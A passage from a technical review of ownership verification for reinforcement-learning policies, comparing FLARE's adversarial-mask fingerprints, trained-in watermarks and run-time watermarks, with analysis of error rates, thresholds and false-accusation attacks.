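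In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) had already solved this problem for an attack. For each action, they prepared a mask meant to make the agent choose that action whatever was on the screen, and they added it only to the newest frame. By switching between masks, they could make a DQN agent follow another policy's choices more than 99% of the time. Calculating a new mask each time, also for the newest frame only, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders. A mask prepared in advance can therefore be faster to use, and also more reliable because there is time to optimise it over thousands of observations.

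FLARE's formula adds the mask to the whole stack at once. A program with access to the policy's input can do this easily, but a verifier who can alter only the incoming frames has to build up the masked stack one frame at a time. In many agents, each new frame replaces the oldest, so the first masked state contains one masked frame and three clean ones. The stack is fully masked only from the fourth state on, which leaves three of the 40 states partly masked. The verifier has to give the source policy the same mixed stacks, or an exact copy might appear to disagree with it.

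The mask may also need changing. FLARE calculates a value for every pixel of every frame in the stack, so the mask's four layers can differ. This works if the agent collects four new frames for each decision, as Tekgul and colleagues describe for their agents, because each frame then stays in one position. If the stack shifts by one frame at a time, a frame keeps the layer it arrived with even after it moves to a position that needs a different layer. A mask with four identical layers avoids this. Tekgul and colleagues built such masks as attacks and found them effective from a strength of 0.006, well below FLARE's limit of 0.05. But nobody seems to have tested whether masks with identical layers can still be made not to affect independent policies.

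### What the test costs the agent

Tekgul and Asokan measured the impact of the test on each source policy, where 0 means no loss of return and 1 means the worst possible play:

| Source policy | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| DQN | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| PPO | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The average impact is about 0.02 for Pong and 0.22 for Ms. Pac-Man. The paper's main text swaps the two games, but its appendix has them right. In Pong, an impact of 0.02 is less than one point per game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C agent would lose roughly 660 of its 3,316 points at an impact of 0.20, if the worst possible score is close to zero. The loss also varies a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.28.

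Tekgul and Asokan attribute the difference to the complexity of Ms. Pac-Man. The games' rules probably matter too. A Pong agent that misses a ball loses one point and starts the next rally on equal terms, while a Ms. Pac-Man agent that runs into a ghost loses a life and the points it would have scored with that life.

The mask has little impact because it is on so briefly. When Tekgul and colleagues left masks on for a whole game of Pong, the DQN agent went from winning by 21 points to losing by 20 or 21, even though the masks were only a fifth as strong as FLARE's.

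Masks can also make physical agents perform worse. Jin and colleagues tested three policies on two surgical practice tasks, removing a piece of foam that stood in for dead tissue and stitching an artificial wound. With a fixed mask applied throughout, the average success rate fell from 72% to 28%. They had designed these masks to do as much damage as possible, and a FLARE-style test would be much shorter. But in stitching, even small errors in direction could snap the needle or drive it into the wrong place. An average impact of 0.02 would be acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery if it meant that one stitch in fifty went badly wrong.

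An agent with a safety limit may already be so close to it that a test could push it over. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a small robot car with a policy trained to break a speed limit in at most 5% of its steps, which it does in 4.2% of steps in normal driving. Over a 300-step drive, that is about 12.6 of the 15 steps allowed, so a 40-step test would put the car over its limit by causing just three more.

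The tested agent may also belong to someone who hasn't stolen anything. Tekgul and Asokan measured the impact only on source policies. The impact on an independent policy should be smaller, since the masks are not supposed to affect it, but this has yet to be measured.

To reduce the impact, Tekgul and Asokan suggest adding the masks at non-critical moments, when choosing a different action wouldn't affect the return. A verifier could find these moments with a measure that Tekgul and colleagues had earlier used to find critical states for their attacks. They convert the network's estimates for the possible actions into shares that add up to 1, then calculate the variance of the shares. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the variance is 0.17, and the agent strongly prefers one action. If they are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the variance is only 0.0005, and the choice probably matters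 little.

This would probably help in Ms. Pac-Man, but a calm stretch may not last for 40 states, so the verifier might need shorter windows in more episodes. A policy that barely prefers one action may also change its choice after slight retraining, which could make an altered copy harder to recognise. For a robot, network outputs are a poor guide to physical danger, so it would be safer to test a surgical robot on a dummy.

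### Who can alter the observations

The verifier has the most control on a test bench or in a simulator, where it can feed the agent any images, read every action and restart the task at will. This removes most of the difficulties of live testing, along with part of FLARE's advantage. Wang criticised the two earliest watermarking methods because they require the verifier to run the suspect agent in an environment whose states the verifier completely controls, but a test bench provides that control. However, the operator has to hand over the agent, perhaps under a licence or a court order, and could hand over a different one. Testing an agent in live use makes such a substitution harder.

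When a game-playing agent runs on somebody else's computer, whether the verifier can change what it observes depends on who runs the game. If the agent connects to the verifier's game server, the verifier can mask the images before sending them. A service that accepts an observation and returns an action is just as convenient, because the verifier can run the game and send masked screens to the service. If the operator runs both the game and the agent, an outsider can watch the agent or perhaps play against it, but can't mask its screen.

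A licensed robot may have an open sensor feed. The wheeled robot in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) steers by a single camera, which sends 30 images a second to its policy through standard robot software. An attacker could switch prepared patterns on and off in these images while the robot was driving, so live masking is technically possible on a physical machine. But a sensible robot operator would secure the feed against such attacks, and this would shut out the verifier too, unless the licence guarantees access for audits.

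FLARE won't work on a stranger's robot that the verifier can only observe from outside. The verifier can't access the camera images, and breaking into the robot to change them would be dangerous and probably illegal. Placing something in front of the camera is a poor substitute, since *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents a printed patch that disrupts many different policies and so wouldn't single out a copy. A run-time watermark like that of Amir and colleagues suits this situation better, if the owner added one before release, because a verifier can detect it on video.

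### Practical failures outside the emulator

Tekgul and Asokan write that verification is possible "at any time during deployment", but they tested it only in an Atari emulator, on policies they had trained or modified themselves. The emulator waits for the agent's next action, delivers every image intact and lets the verifier see which action the policy chose. The timing measurements and robot experiments make live masking plausible outside the emulator, but they don't show that it would identify a copy under ordinary working conditions.

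Preprocessing is one likely source of trouble. Tekgul and colleagues' agents shrink the Atari screen, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, to 84 by 84 pixels and convert it to grey. A verifier who can change only the original screen must design a change that becomes the right mask after these steps. If the operator crops or compresses the images differently, the mask may be distorted. When Jin and colleagues applied ordinary JPEG compression to images with a fixed mask, one policy's success rate recovered from 0.6 to 0.8, close to its normal 0.9. Such compression would help an operator in daily use, but it could also hide a copied policy from a fingerprint test.

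Clipping weakens a mask too. Pixels can't be darker than black or brighter than white, so Hussenot and colleagues clip any pixel value that the mask pushes outside that range. On a black background, this removes every part of the mask that should darken the image, which may be about half of it. The owner should apply the same limits when making the masks, to avoid choosing ones that work only without clipping.

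Failures like these usually make a copy more likely to pass as independent, because the suspect policy's actions will differ more often from the source policy's if the source receives the full mask and the suspect a weakened one. If the mask loses its effect on both, an independent policy may be mistaken for a copy, but the additional check on the source policy's unmasked actions would reveal this.

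Delays can also make the comparison unreliable. If a robot takes two time steps to respond and the verifier pairs each action with the latest image, even an exact copy will seem to disagree with its source. The recorded action may also differ from the one the policy chose. Some experiments in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use small games that repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25. A verifier who saw only the executed actions there might find that an exact copy agreed with its source in as few as 75% of states.

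Finally, an episode may end too soon. The verifier chooses the starting moment based on the length of a single earlier episode, but lengths vary. If the first episode had 900 states and the next has only 700, there is a 23% chance that fewer than 40 states will remain. The mask may also cut the episode short by making the agent lose, and Tekgul and Asokan warn that a quick failure can leave too little data to calculate the agreement. Breakout would be difficult for this reason, since Tekgul and colleagues found that it often ended so quickly under attack that their attack detector couldn't collect enough actions. The verifier can use the same mask in further episodes until it has 40 masked states, but this makes the test longer and disrupts the agent more.

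## Judging the result: thresholds, votes and false accusations

The test gives the verifier ten numbers, one action agreement for each mask. Tekgul and Asokan turn these numbers into a verdict by majority vote. A mask counts as a vote for "copy" if its agreement is at least 0.5, i.e. if at least 20 of the 40 actions match. The verdict is "copy" if there are at least six such votes, so a tie clears the suspect.

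An invented scorecard shows how this works:

| Mask | Matching actions out of 40 | Agreement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.00 | copy |
| 2 | 38 | 0.95 | copy |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | independent |
| 4 | 36 | 0.90 | copy |
| 5 | 22 | 0.55 | copy |
| 6 | 0 | 0.00 | independent |
| 7 | 40 | 1.00 | copy |
| 8 | 18 | 0.45 | independent |
| 9 | 34 | 0.85 | copy |
| 10 | 4 | 0.10 | independent |

Six votes to four is the smallest majority that can identify the suspect as a copy. If mask 5 had produced 19 matches instead of 22, the vote would have tied and cleared the suspect. The average agreement, which Tekgul and Asokan report alongside the verdict as a measure of confidence, would have fallen only from 0.59 to 0.58. The vote and the average can even disagree. If four masks had agreement of 1.00 and six had 0.40, the average would be 0.64, but the vote would clear the suspect.

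### Where the threshold of 0.5 comes from

Agreement was close to 1 for exact copies in most cases. For independent policies, it averaged less than 0.5 for every source policy, and the majority vote was always "independent". Occasionally, one or two masks reached 0.5 on an independent policy, even though the policy behaved differently from the source without the mask, so Tekgul and Asokan advise against relying on a few masks. They found that about five were enough for a confident verdict and used ten.

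They also used ROC curves, which plot correct alarms against false alarms as the threshold moves, to find the best threshold. For each source policy, they tested the policy itself, three fine-tuned copies and three independent policies, counting each mask as a separate test. The best threshold was 0.5 in Pong and 0.68 in Ms. Pac-Man, or 20 and 28 matches out of 40. On the invented scorecard, a threshold of 0.68 would remove mask 5's vote and clear the suspect.

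Tekgul and Asokan nevertheless used a threshold of 0.5 in both games. In Ms. Pac-Man, this makes accusations more likely than the threshold their own curves support, yet they wrongly accused no independent policy. But according to their conference slides, they chose 0.5 from these curves, so they used some of the same policies to choose the threshold and to test it. Error rates measured this way tend to be lower than they would be on new policies.

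*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of setting a threshold for image classifiers. A verifier can use the highest score among independent models, the lowest score among copies, or a value in between. For the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, these thresholds were 28%, 87% and 57.5%. The lowest threshold makes false accusations easy and the highest lets altered copies escape, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider the middle one the most sensible. They also want the verifier to fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any.

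*IrisFP* (2026), a fingerprinting method based on adversarial examples, sets a separate threshold for each fingerprint, using known copies and known independent models. This could help FLARE, because a mask on which independent policies reach 0.45 needs a higher threshold than one on which they reach 0.05. But the verifier would have to calculate these thresholds, because an accuser who could set them would have another way to cheat.

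### How much evidence ten masks provide

If a suspect policy chose among the four actions at random, it would agree with the source policy a quarter of the time. If the 40 choices were also independent of each other, the chance of 20 or more matches would be about 0.0006, and the chance of this happening with at least six of ten masks would be about 7 in a billion billion. That figure is not sound evidence for a court, because the assumptions of random choice and independence are both wrong.

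Independent policies don't act at random under a mask. If the source policy chooses action a with probability $p_a$ and the suspect policy chooses it with probability $q_a$, and nothing else connects their choices, the expected agreement is

$$\sum_a p_a\, q_a$$

Suppose a mask makes the source policy choose one action 80% of the time and the other three equally often. If the mask pushes an independent policy into the same action just as often, the two will agree in about 65% of states. If it pushes the independent policy into a different action, they will agree in about 12%. The vote then depends largely on which action each policy favours under the mask.

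The 40 choices aren't independent either. They span less than three seconds of play, and consecutive screens look almost the same, so two policies that agree on one screen will probably agree on the next. The standard deviations that Tekgul and Asokan report show how strong this effect is. If the choices were independent and agreement averaged 0.5, the standard deviation between windows would be about 0.08. Many of the reported values are between 0.35 and 0.47, and the maximum is about 0.5, reached when half of the windows agree completely and the other half not at all.

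One can convert a spread into the number of independent choices that would produce it. If m is the average agreement and s is the standard deviation, that number is

$$n = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2}$$

In one Pong experiment, m was 0.45 and s was 0.47, which gives n = 1.1. For a fine-tuned copy in Ms. Pac-Man, m was 0.62 and s was 0.35, which gives n = 1.9. A window of 40 actions therefore gave about as much information as one or two independent actions, and the whole test is closer to a sample of ten than to one of 400. Some of the spread comes from differences between masks rather than repetition within a window, but either way the verifier learns more from another mask than from a longer window.

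It therefore makes sense to treat each mask as a single vote and ask how often the majority will be wrong. If each mask wrongly votes "copy" with probability q, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false accusation is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}$$

| Chance that one mask is wrong | Chance of six or more wrong votes | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 in 6,800 |
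| 0.2 | 0.006 | 1 in 157 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 1 in 21 |

With five masks and an error rate of 0.2, the chance of three or more wrong votes would be 0.058, so using ten masks instead of five makes a false accusation about nine times less likely.

The masks' errors probably aren't independent, however. All ten masks come from the same source policy and the same recorded episode, and some independent policies will resemble the source more than others. Suppose one independent policy in five closely resembles the source, and each mask errs with probability 0.6 on that policy and 0.1 on the other four. The average error rate is still 0.2, but the chance of a false accusation rises from 0.006 to 0.127. Almost all of these accusations would be against the policies that closely resemble the source. More masks wouldn't help, because they would make a wrong majority on those policies even more likely.

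A verifier who worries about this can require more than six votes. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a fingerprinting method for language models, derives the required number from test data. It first puts an upper limit on the error rate of a single response. If n test responses from unrelated models produce no false alarm, the limit at a confidence level of 1 − β is

$$p_0 = 1 - \beta^{1/n}$$

The method then sets the threshold at 22 matching responses out of 100, because that many would be too unlikely at that error rate. For a tolerated risk of 1 in 1,000, the same reasoning would require seven votes in FLARE if each mask errs at most 20% of the time, and nine if it errs up to 30%. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A stricter rule will miss more copies that a thief has altered.

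### What "no false positives" is based on

Tekgul and Asokan report no false positives, meaning the test never identified an independent policy as a copy. In each game, they had three source policies and fifteen independent ones, five for each training algorithm. If each source policy was compared with all fifteen, the result covers 90 pairs across the two games.

In 30 of these pairs, both policies used the same algorithm. But FLARE had also used the independent policy to make the masks, so a good result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a policy it had not used.

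The other 60 pairs are a fairer test, because the independent policy played no part in making the masks. If they were 60 separate trials, no errors in 60 would put the true error rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence. But each independent policy appears in two of the pairs, and counting only the 30 different policies raises the limit to 9.5%. Each source policy's masks also appear in ten pairs. If a bad set of masks tends to cause many false accusations at once, only the six source policies count as separate trials, and the limit rises to 39%.

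The 60 pairs are also easier to tell apart, because the policies in each pair were trained with different algorithms, and adversarial changes transfer less well between such policies. In 40 of the pairs, the network architecture differed too. An honest competitor may well have used the same public code as the owner, and therefore the same algorithm and architecture. The main experiment includes no independent policy of this kind that FLARE hadn't already used.

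A better test wouldn't require more training. FLARE could make the masks with four of the five same-algorithm policies, test them on the fifth, and repeat this until each had been left out once. That would give 30 new pairs across the six source policies. Bringing the limit down to 1%, however, would require 299 independent policies with no errors, and training that many Atari agents one after another would take roughly one to ten months.

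Run-time watermarks have an advantage over fingerprints in setting the threshold, because the verifier can try wrong keys, which fingerprints don't have. With the robot watermark of Liu and colleagues, the verifier can score the same recording against any number of wrong keys, without training anything, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them pass. Liu and colleagues also checked this threshold on runs without a watermark. At most 1% of these runs passed in three of four combinations of model and robot, but up to 2.4% passed in the fourth, because the unmarked movements happened to correlate slightly with the key. Wrong keys therefore can't fully replace tests on unmarked policies, but they provide much more data than a handful of trained controls.

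Even a small error rate matters if an owner tests many agents. Suppose 5 of 100 suspect agents are copies, and the test catches all five but also flags 5% of the others. The owner would accuse about ten developers, about half of them innocent. *LiteGuard* recommends treating a fingerprint match as preliminary evidence from a screening test, since a mistaken claim can lead to legal costs and a damaged reputation. A FLARE match could justify asking a court to let an expert compare the weights.

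### Masks designed to accuse the innocent

A dishonest accuser can deliberately look for evidence that fits other people's models, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed for image classifiers. The accuser trains a model, makes adversarial images that fool as many other models as possible, and registers them as its own model's fingerprint. When another developer later releases an independent model, the images fool that model too, and the accuser claims it is a copy.

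They attacked six ownership tests, four watermarks and two fingerprints, and with the middle threshold the false claims succeeded against all six. With the strictest threshold, most still succeeded, failing only against one watermark on two of the three datasets and against another watermark in a single setting. Against the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the false evidence matched an independent model on 94.3% of the images, above the strictest threshold of 87%. They even falsely claimed ownership of the commercial face-analysis model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, about which they knew almost nothing. The accuser's own model can also be mediocre, since on CIFAR-10 a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3%.

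Tekgul and Asokan (Asokan is also one of the researchers behind the attack) tried a version of it on FLARE. They gave the role of accuser to one of the five independent policies, choosing the one that behaved most like the source policy. The accuser made masks without the part of the loss that protects other policies and without checking the non-transferability score. The source policy was now the innocent party, and the remaining independent policies with the same algorithm were the controls. This table gives the average agreement, with the number of votes for "copy" out of ten in brackets:

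| Game and algorithm | Accused, mask size 0.05 | Controls, mask size 0.05 | Accused, mask size 0.2 | Controls, mask size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.45 (5) | 0.32 (3) | 0.40 (4) | 0.30 (3) |
| Pong, DQN | 0.37 (4) | 0.01 (1) | 0.33 (3) | 0.05 (1) |
| Pong, PPO | 0.56 (5) | 0.56 (6) | 0.76 (8) | 0.59 (6) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.00 (0) | 0.15 (1) | 0.14 (1) | 0.13 (2) |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 0.23 (2) | 0.26 (2) | 0.00 (0) | 0.24 (3) |
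| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 0.19 (1) | 0.10 (0) | 0.07 (1) | 0.80 (8) |

(The 0.01 is probably a misprint, since one vote for "copy" among ten masks already implies an average of at least 0.05.)

At FLARE's normal mask size of 0.05, the average agreement reached one half only for PPO in Pong. Tekgul and Asokan count this as a successful false claim, although a 5 to 5 tie clears the accused policy under their voting rule. The controls did worse, averaging six votes for "copy". The A2C policy in Pong was also one vote short of being wrongly judged a copy.

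Larger masks made the PPO results worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, masks of size 0.2 hardly affected the accused policy, but agreement with the controls reached 0.80. The accusation failed against this policy but would probably have succeeded against a different PPO agent.

This attack was also fairly weak, because the accuser only stopped protecting other policies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained up to ten extra models and made sure that their images fooled those as well. A determined accuser could likewise train extra policies, make masks that fool them, and keep only the masks that produce the highest agreement. Hussenot and colleagues' masks, which make an agent choose one given action whatever is on the screen, would be a natural starting point. Nobody seems to have tried this against FLARE, so its resistance to false claims is uncertain even at the normal mask size.

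An accuser can also cheat by making the test too easy. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered images so that every classifier would recognise them with great confidence. For one existing fingerprint, this reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies were at a distance of 0.108, so the independent models looked more similar to the accuser's model than the copies did. The equivalent for FLARE would be a mask that does nothing, which the verifier can detect by also recording the source policy's unmasked actions.

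### Watermarks with the same problem

Liu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed sixteen ownership tests for classifiers, eleven of them watermarks, and concluded that their false-accusation attack applies to all of them. In most of these watermarks, an honest owner trains the model to give wrong answers to a secret set of images. A dishonest accuser skips the training and alters the images until any model gets them wrong. The verifier sees only a list of images and expected answers, which looks the same in both cases.

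The attack doesn't cover watermarks that an owner writes directly into a model's weights. However, these watermarks are easy to remove, and the verifier needs access to the suspect model's weights to find them.

The survey included no reinforcement learning policies, but trained-in watermarks for policies have a similar structure. In Chen and colleagues' method, the evidence is the distribution of a policy's actions over a set of states chosen by the owner. A dishonest owner might not even need adversarial examples, because they could pick states in which every competent agent does the same thing. A verifier could expose this by running a few independent policies on the same states.

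Run-time watermarks are less vulnerable, because the evidence is a correlation with random numbers generated from a key, and no choice of input can produce it. An accuser can still try many keys on a recording until one fits. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, one wrong key in 1,000 passed the test, so finding one would take about 1,000 guesses on average. They also searched for a key step by step. The key they found fitted a single recording by luck but scored −1.3 on a group of 16, where the threshold was 11.8 and the true key scored 39.0. Guessing becomes much less useful if the owner has to register one key before the verifier makes the recordings.

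The same precaution matters for Amir and colleagues' watermark, whose key is a random seed and a frequency band. Without registration, an accuser could try many seeds and bands on published video of a competitor's robot.

### Limits, controls and registration

Tekgul and Asokan propose that the verifier reject any mask larger than the permitted size. This is easy to check and would have stopped the claims with large masks, but not the PPO case at 0.05. For that case, they suggest that the verifier train or find other independent PPO policies and reject the claim if the masks identify all of them as copies.

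Rejecting a claim only if the masks wrongly flag all of the independent control policies is too lenient, because masks that flag half of them would pass despite being worthless as evidence. It would be better to reject the claim if the masks flag even one control, or more than a small share of a large set.

The controls should also be new and secret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that an accuser who can submit repeated claims may learn how the verifier's models behave and design evidence that does not implicate those models. They recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for each one.

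Someone who has stolen a policy can also make masks for it, and these will work on the owner's agent because it runs the same policy. Each side then has valid evidence against the other. To settle such disputes, the owner can register the policy before releasing it by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the policy and its masks. The code reveals nothing about them, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. With a trusted timestamp, it proves that the owner had the policy first.

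A timestamp makes false accusations harder, because the accuser's masks have to work on a policy that doesn't exist yet. Without one, an accuser could tailor masks to a particular competitor's agent, and the verifier wouldn't catch this by testing the controls, because the masks wouldn't affect them. A timestamp doesn't stop an accuser who registers masks that work on everybody's policies and then waits for a competitor to release one. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

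Shao and colleagues propose also requiring the owner to make the fingerprint produce a signature fixed in advance, instead of just comparing the two models' outputs. They report that this blocked every false claim they tried and caused no false alarms. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues made successful false claims against two watermarks that also prescribe particular wrong answers, so a fixed target doesn't rule out false claims. The main versions of Shao and colleagues' method also use the model's raw output scores, whereas a tester can see only a policy's actions.

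A simpler solution for FLARE is to let the verifier make the masks. The owner would register only the policy, and if a dispute arose, the verifier would generate the masks using its own independent policies. The accuser would then have no masks to manipulate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that this works well for fingerprints because they can be made at any time after training, whereas for a trained-in watermark the verifier would have to be involved before release. The drawback is that the verifier would have to train independent policies for every new task.

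## Watermarks trained into the policy

With a trained-in watermark, the owner chooses a distinctive response and teaches it to the policy before release, whereas FLARE searches for one afterwards.

### A second environment that never occurs in the task

Behzadan and Hsu keep the unusual response out of the real task. They train one policy in two environments, the real task and a small artificial one that only the owner knows. Both have the same actions, and their states have the same number of values, so one network can handle both. But none of the artificial states can occur in the real task. In each artificial state, one action earns a reward and leads to the next state, while any other action earns a penalty. The states form a loop, so a policy that has learned the right actions can keep cycling through them until the episode ends.

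Their example is CartPole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. In the real task, the position stays between −4.8 and 4.8 and the angle between −24 and 24 degrees, so Behzadan and Hsu placed four states just outside these limits, with both speeds at zero:

| State | Cart position | Pole angle | Right action | Next state |
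|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | push right | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 25° | push left | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −25° | push right | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25° | push left | 1 |

The policy gains 1 point for each right action and loses 1 point for a wrong one, which also ends the episode. During training, the policy played one episode of this loop after every ten ordinary episodes.

The marked policy, trained with DQN, averaged the maximum of 500 points in the secret environment as well as in ordinary CartPole. Unmarked policies played ordinary CartPole equally well but averaged only 1.4 (DQN), 2.43 (PPO) and 2.81 (A2C) points in the secret environment.

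The gap between 500 and 3 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because an episode of 500 steps repeats the same four states 125 times, and a deterministic policy takes the same action in a given state each time. With two actions and four states, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of choices, one of which follows the loop indefinitely. If an independent policy's actions in these unfamiliar states were effectively random, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 500. With ten states and four actions, the chance would be about one in a million. Behzadan and Hsu recognise that a more complicated loop is harder to follow by accident but takes longer to learn. Even the simple loop slowed training, though they don't say by how much.

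If a suspect policy follows the loop imperfectly, its average score serves as a measure of how likely it is to be a copy. This makes the test fairly tolerant of randomness. If a marked policy chose 2% of its actions at random, half of these would be wrong, so it would take about 100 steps on average before making a mistake, far more than the unmarked policies managed.

The experiment covers one watermarked policy on one easy task. Tekgul and Asokan object that nothing guarantees a policy will keep such a watermark while it learns a complex task.

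The strange environment also reveals the test, which is why Chen and colleagues want tests to use ordinary states. A few lines of code could detect an impossible cart position and return random actions, without changing the stolen policy. The operator would also have to let the verifier take the agent out of its normal task and run it in the artificial environment.

### Unusual actions in ordinary states

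Chen and colleagues therefore put the watermark into states that occur in the task itself. To do this safely, they look for *damage-free* states, in which the policy has no strong preference for one action and could take any other action without spoiling the episode. If P is the list of probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in state s, and a* is the most probable action, the two conditions are

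$$\mathrm{Var}(P) < v, \qquad \min_{a \neq a^*} \mathrm{score}(s, a) > c$$

Here score(s, a) is the agent's final score if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. For CartPole, Chen and colleagues set v to 0.15 and c to 195. (They used a version of the task in which the highest score is 200.)

The first condition is loose. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the variance is (p − 0.5)², so a state can qualify even if the policy chooses one action with probability 0.88. For a deterministic policy, the condition can't distinguish between states, because one action always has probability 1 and the others 0. The selection of states therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

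The owner searches for these states by brute force. Starting from a random state, the owner tries every alternative action, plays each resulting episode to the end, and checks the lowest score. If the state passes, the owner moves on to the next one, until the sequence reaches the required length (six states in CartPole). If any state fails, the search starts again elsewhere. This is easy in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but hardly feasible on a physical robot, which might drive into a wall while trying every action.

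The search also tests only one unusual action at a time, and several in a row may be harmful even if each is harmless alone. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in CartPole, where a policy that took the opposite action in all six states would drop the pole. They therefore changed the action only in every second state.

To teach the policy the unusual actions, the owner adds a bonus η to the normal reward r:

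$$r_e(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \eta & \text{if } s \text{ is a watermark state and } a \text{ is its unusual action} \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In CartPole the normal reward is 1 per step, and the bonus was 10. Every tenth training episode began from a position that led through the chosen states. Once the policy reached its target score, Chen and colleagues stopped training, ran the policy from the first state of each sequence, and recorded the action probabilities it had learned, which serve as the watermark. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn the unusual actions perfectly, as long as its probabilities in those states are distinctive.

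The test compares them with the suspect policy's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a sequence of L states, the distance is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_a p_{i,a} \ln \frac{p_{i,a}}{p'_{i,a}}$$

where p is the recorded probability of action a in state i and p′ is the suspect's. With several sequences, the verifier averages their distances. If the result is at most 0.5, the suspect counts as a copy.

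Suppose that the marked policy pushes left with a probability of 0.8 in one of its watermark states. An altered copy has shifted slightly to 0.75, while an independent policy prefers to push right:

| Suspect | Left | Right | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) | 0.007 |
| Independent policy | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.30) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.70) | 0.53 |

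If the independent policy's distance is 0.53 in three of the six states and 0.02 in the other three, where the owner changed nothing, its total is 1.65, and the test does not flag it as a copy. The altered copy's total is only about 0.04 if all six states are like the one in the table.

For deterministic policies, the distance is always either zero or infinite. Each state adds ln(1/1) = 0 if the suspect takes the recorded action, and ln(1/0), which has no finite value, if it takes a different one. The watermark is then effectively a list of actions that the suspect has to match exactly.

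### What the verifier needs for this test

A verifier with black-box access can't read the suspect agent's action probabilities, so it has to estimate them by counting actions. Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 actions in each watermark state, or 60,000 for a sequence of six, compared with 400 for FLARE's whole test. The verifier must therefore be able to return the agent to the same state thousands of times. FLARE requires less control over what the agent observes because it adds its masks to whatever the agent is already seeing.

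The repetition could also reveal the test, because no ordinary task shows an agent the same state 10,000 times.

Such a large sample is probably unnecessary. With 100 actions per state, each estimated probability would typically be off by at most 0.05. In a task with two actions, this would add about 0.005 per state to the distance between a policy and an exact copy, which is small compared with the threshold of 0.5. A verifier might therefore manage with 600 actions instead of 60,000. Rare actions would need more care, because the formula fails if an action with a recorded probability above zero never appears in the sample.

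### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested stochastic policies on CartPole and deterministic DQN policies on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. They either trained the mark in from the start or added it to a finished policy by fine-tuning:

| | CartPole, from the start | CartPole, fine-tuned | LunarLander, from the start | LunarLander, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
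| Marked policies detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Unmarked policies wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Average score of marked policies | 197.6 | 196.2 | 201.6 | 200.8 |
| Score that counts as solving the task | 195 | 195 | 200 | 200 |

For each task they used 20 marked policies. Their controls were 120 unmarked policies in CartPole and 80 in LunarLander, more than Tekgul and Asokan had. The CartPole controls are also well chosen, because they include the 20 original policies from before watermarking, which should be the hardest to tell apart from the marked ones.

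A test that wrongly flags 4% to 6% of innocent policies is still too unreliable to support an accusation of theft. The weaker CartPole results probably arose because some unmarked policies had similar probabilities in the watermark states by chance, which can easily happen when there are only two actions and the owner has changed only half of the states. Chen and colleagues attribute the results to errors in estimating the probabilities, but with 10,000 actions per state, these errors are only about half a percentage point, far too small to change many verdicts.

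The scores show that a marked policy can still solve the task. They are weaker evidence of how much the mark would reduce the performance of a policy trained to play as well as possible, because Chen and colleagues stopped training as soon as a policy reached the required score. Marked policies took slightly longer to reach that score, and in CartPole the scores fluctuated widely during fine-tuning.

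The fine-tuned policies matter for the comparison with fingerprinting because they show that the owner can add the mark to a finished policy with a short extra round of training. The owner does have to change the weights before releasing them, since copies taken earlier won't carry the mark.

### A hidden message in a robot model's training images

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but they are still policies that someone can copy. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardVLA, a method that watermarks these models without teaching them any unusual action.

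The owner hides a short message (010101 in the experiments) in the images used for fine-tuning. A separate neural network encodes the message by slightly changing the pixels, while the movements the model should learn stay the same. For one of the three models tested, the owner instead warps the images slightly in a secret pattern. The model still learns its job, but the altered images also leave a trace in its weights.

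The trace doesn't show in the robot's normal movements, so the owner trains a detector for it. The models have a vision network, a projector that converts its output into a form the language model can use, the language model itself, and a final part that produces the movements. To test a model, the verifier replaces its projector and final part with the owner's versions. The new final part outputs the probability that the model carries the mark.

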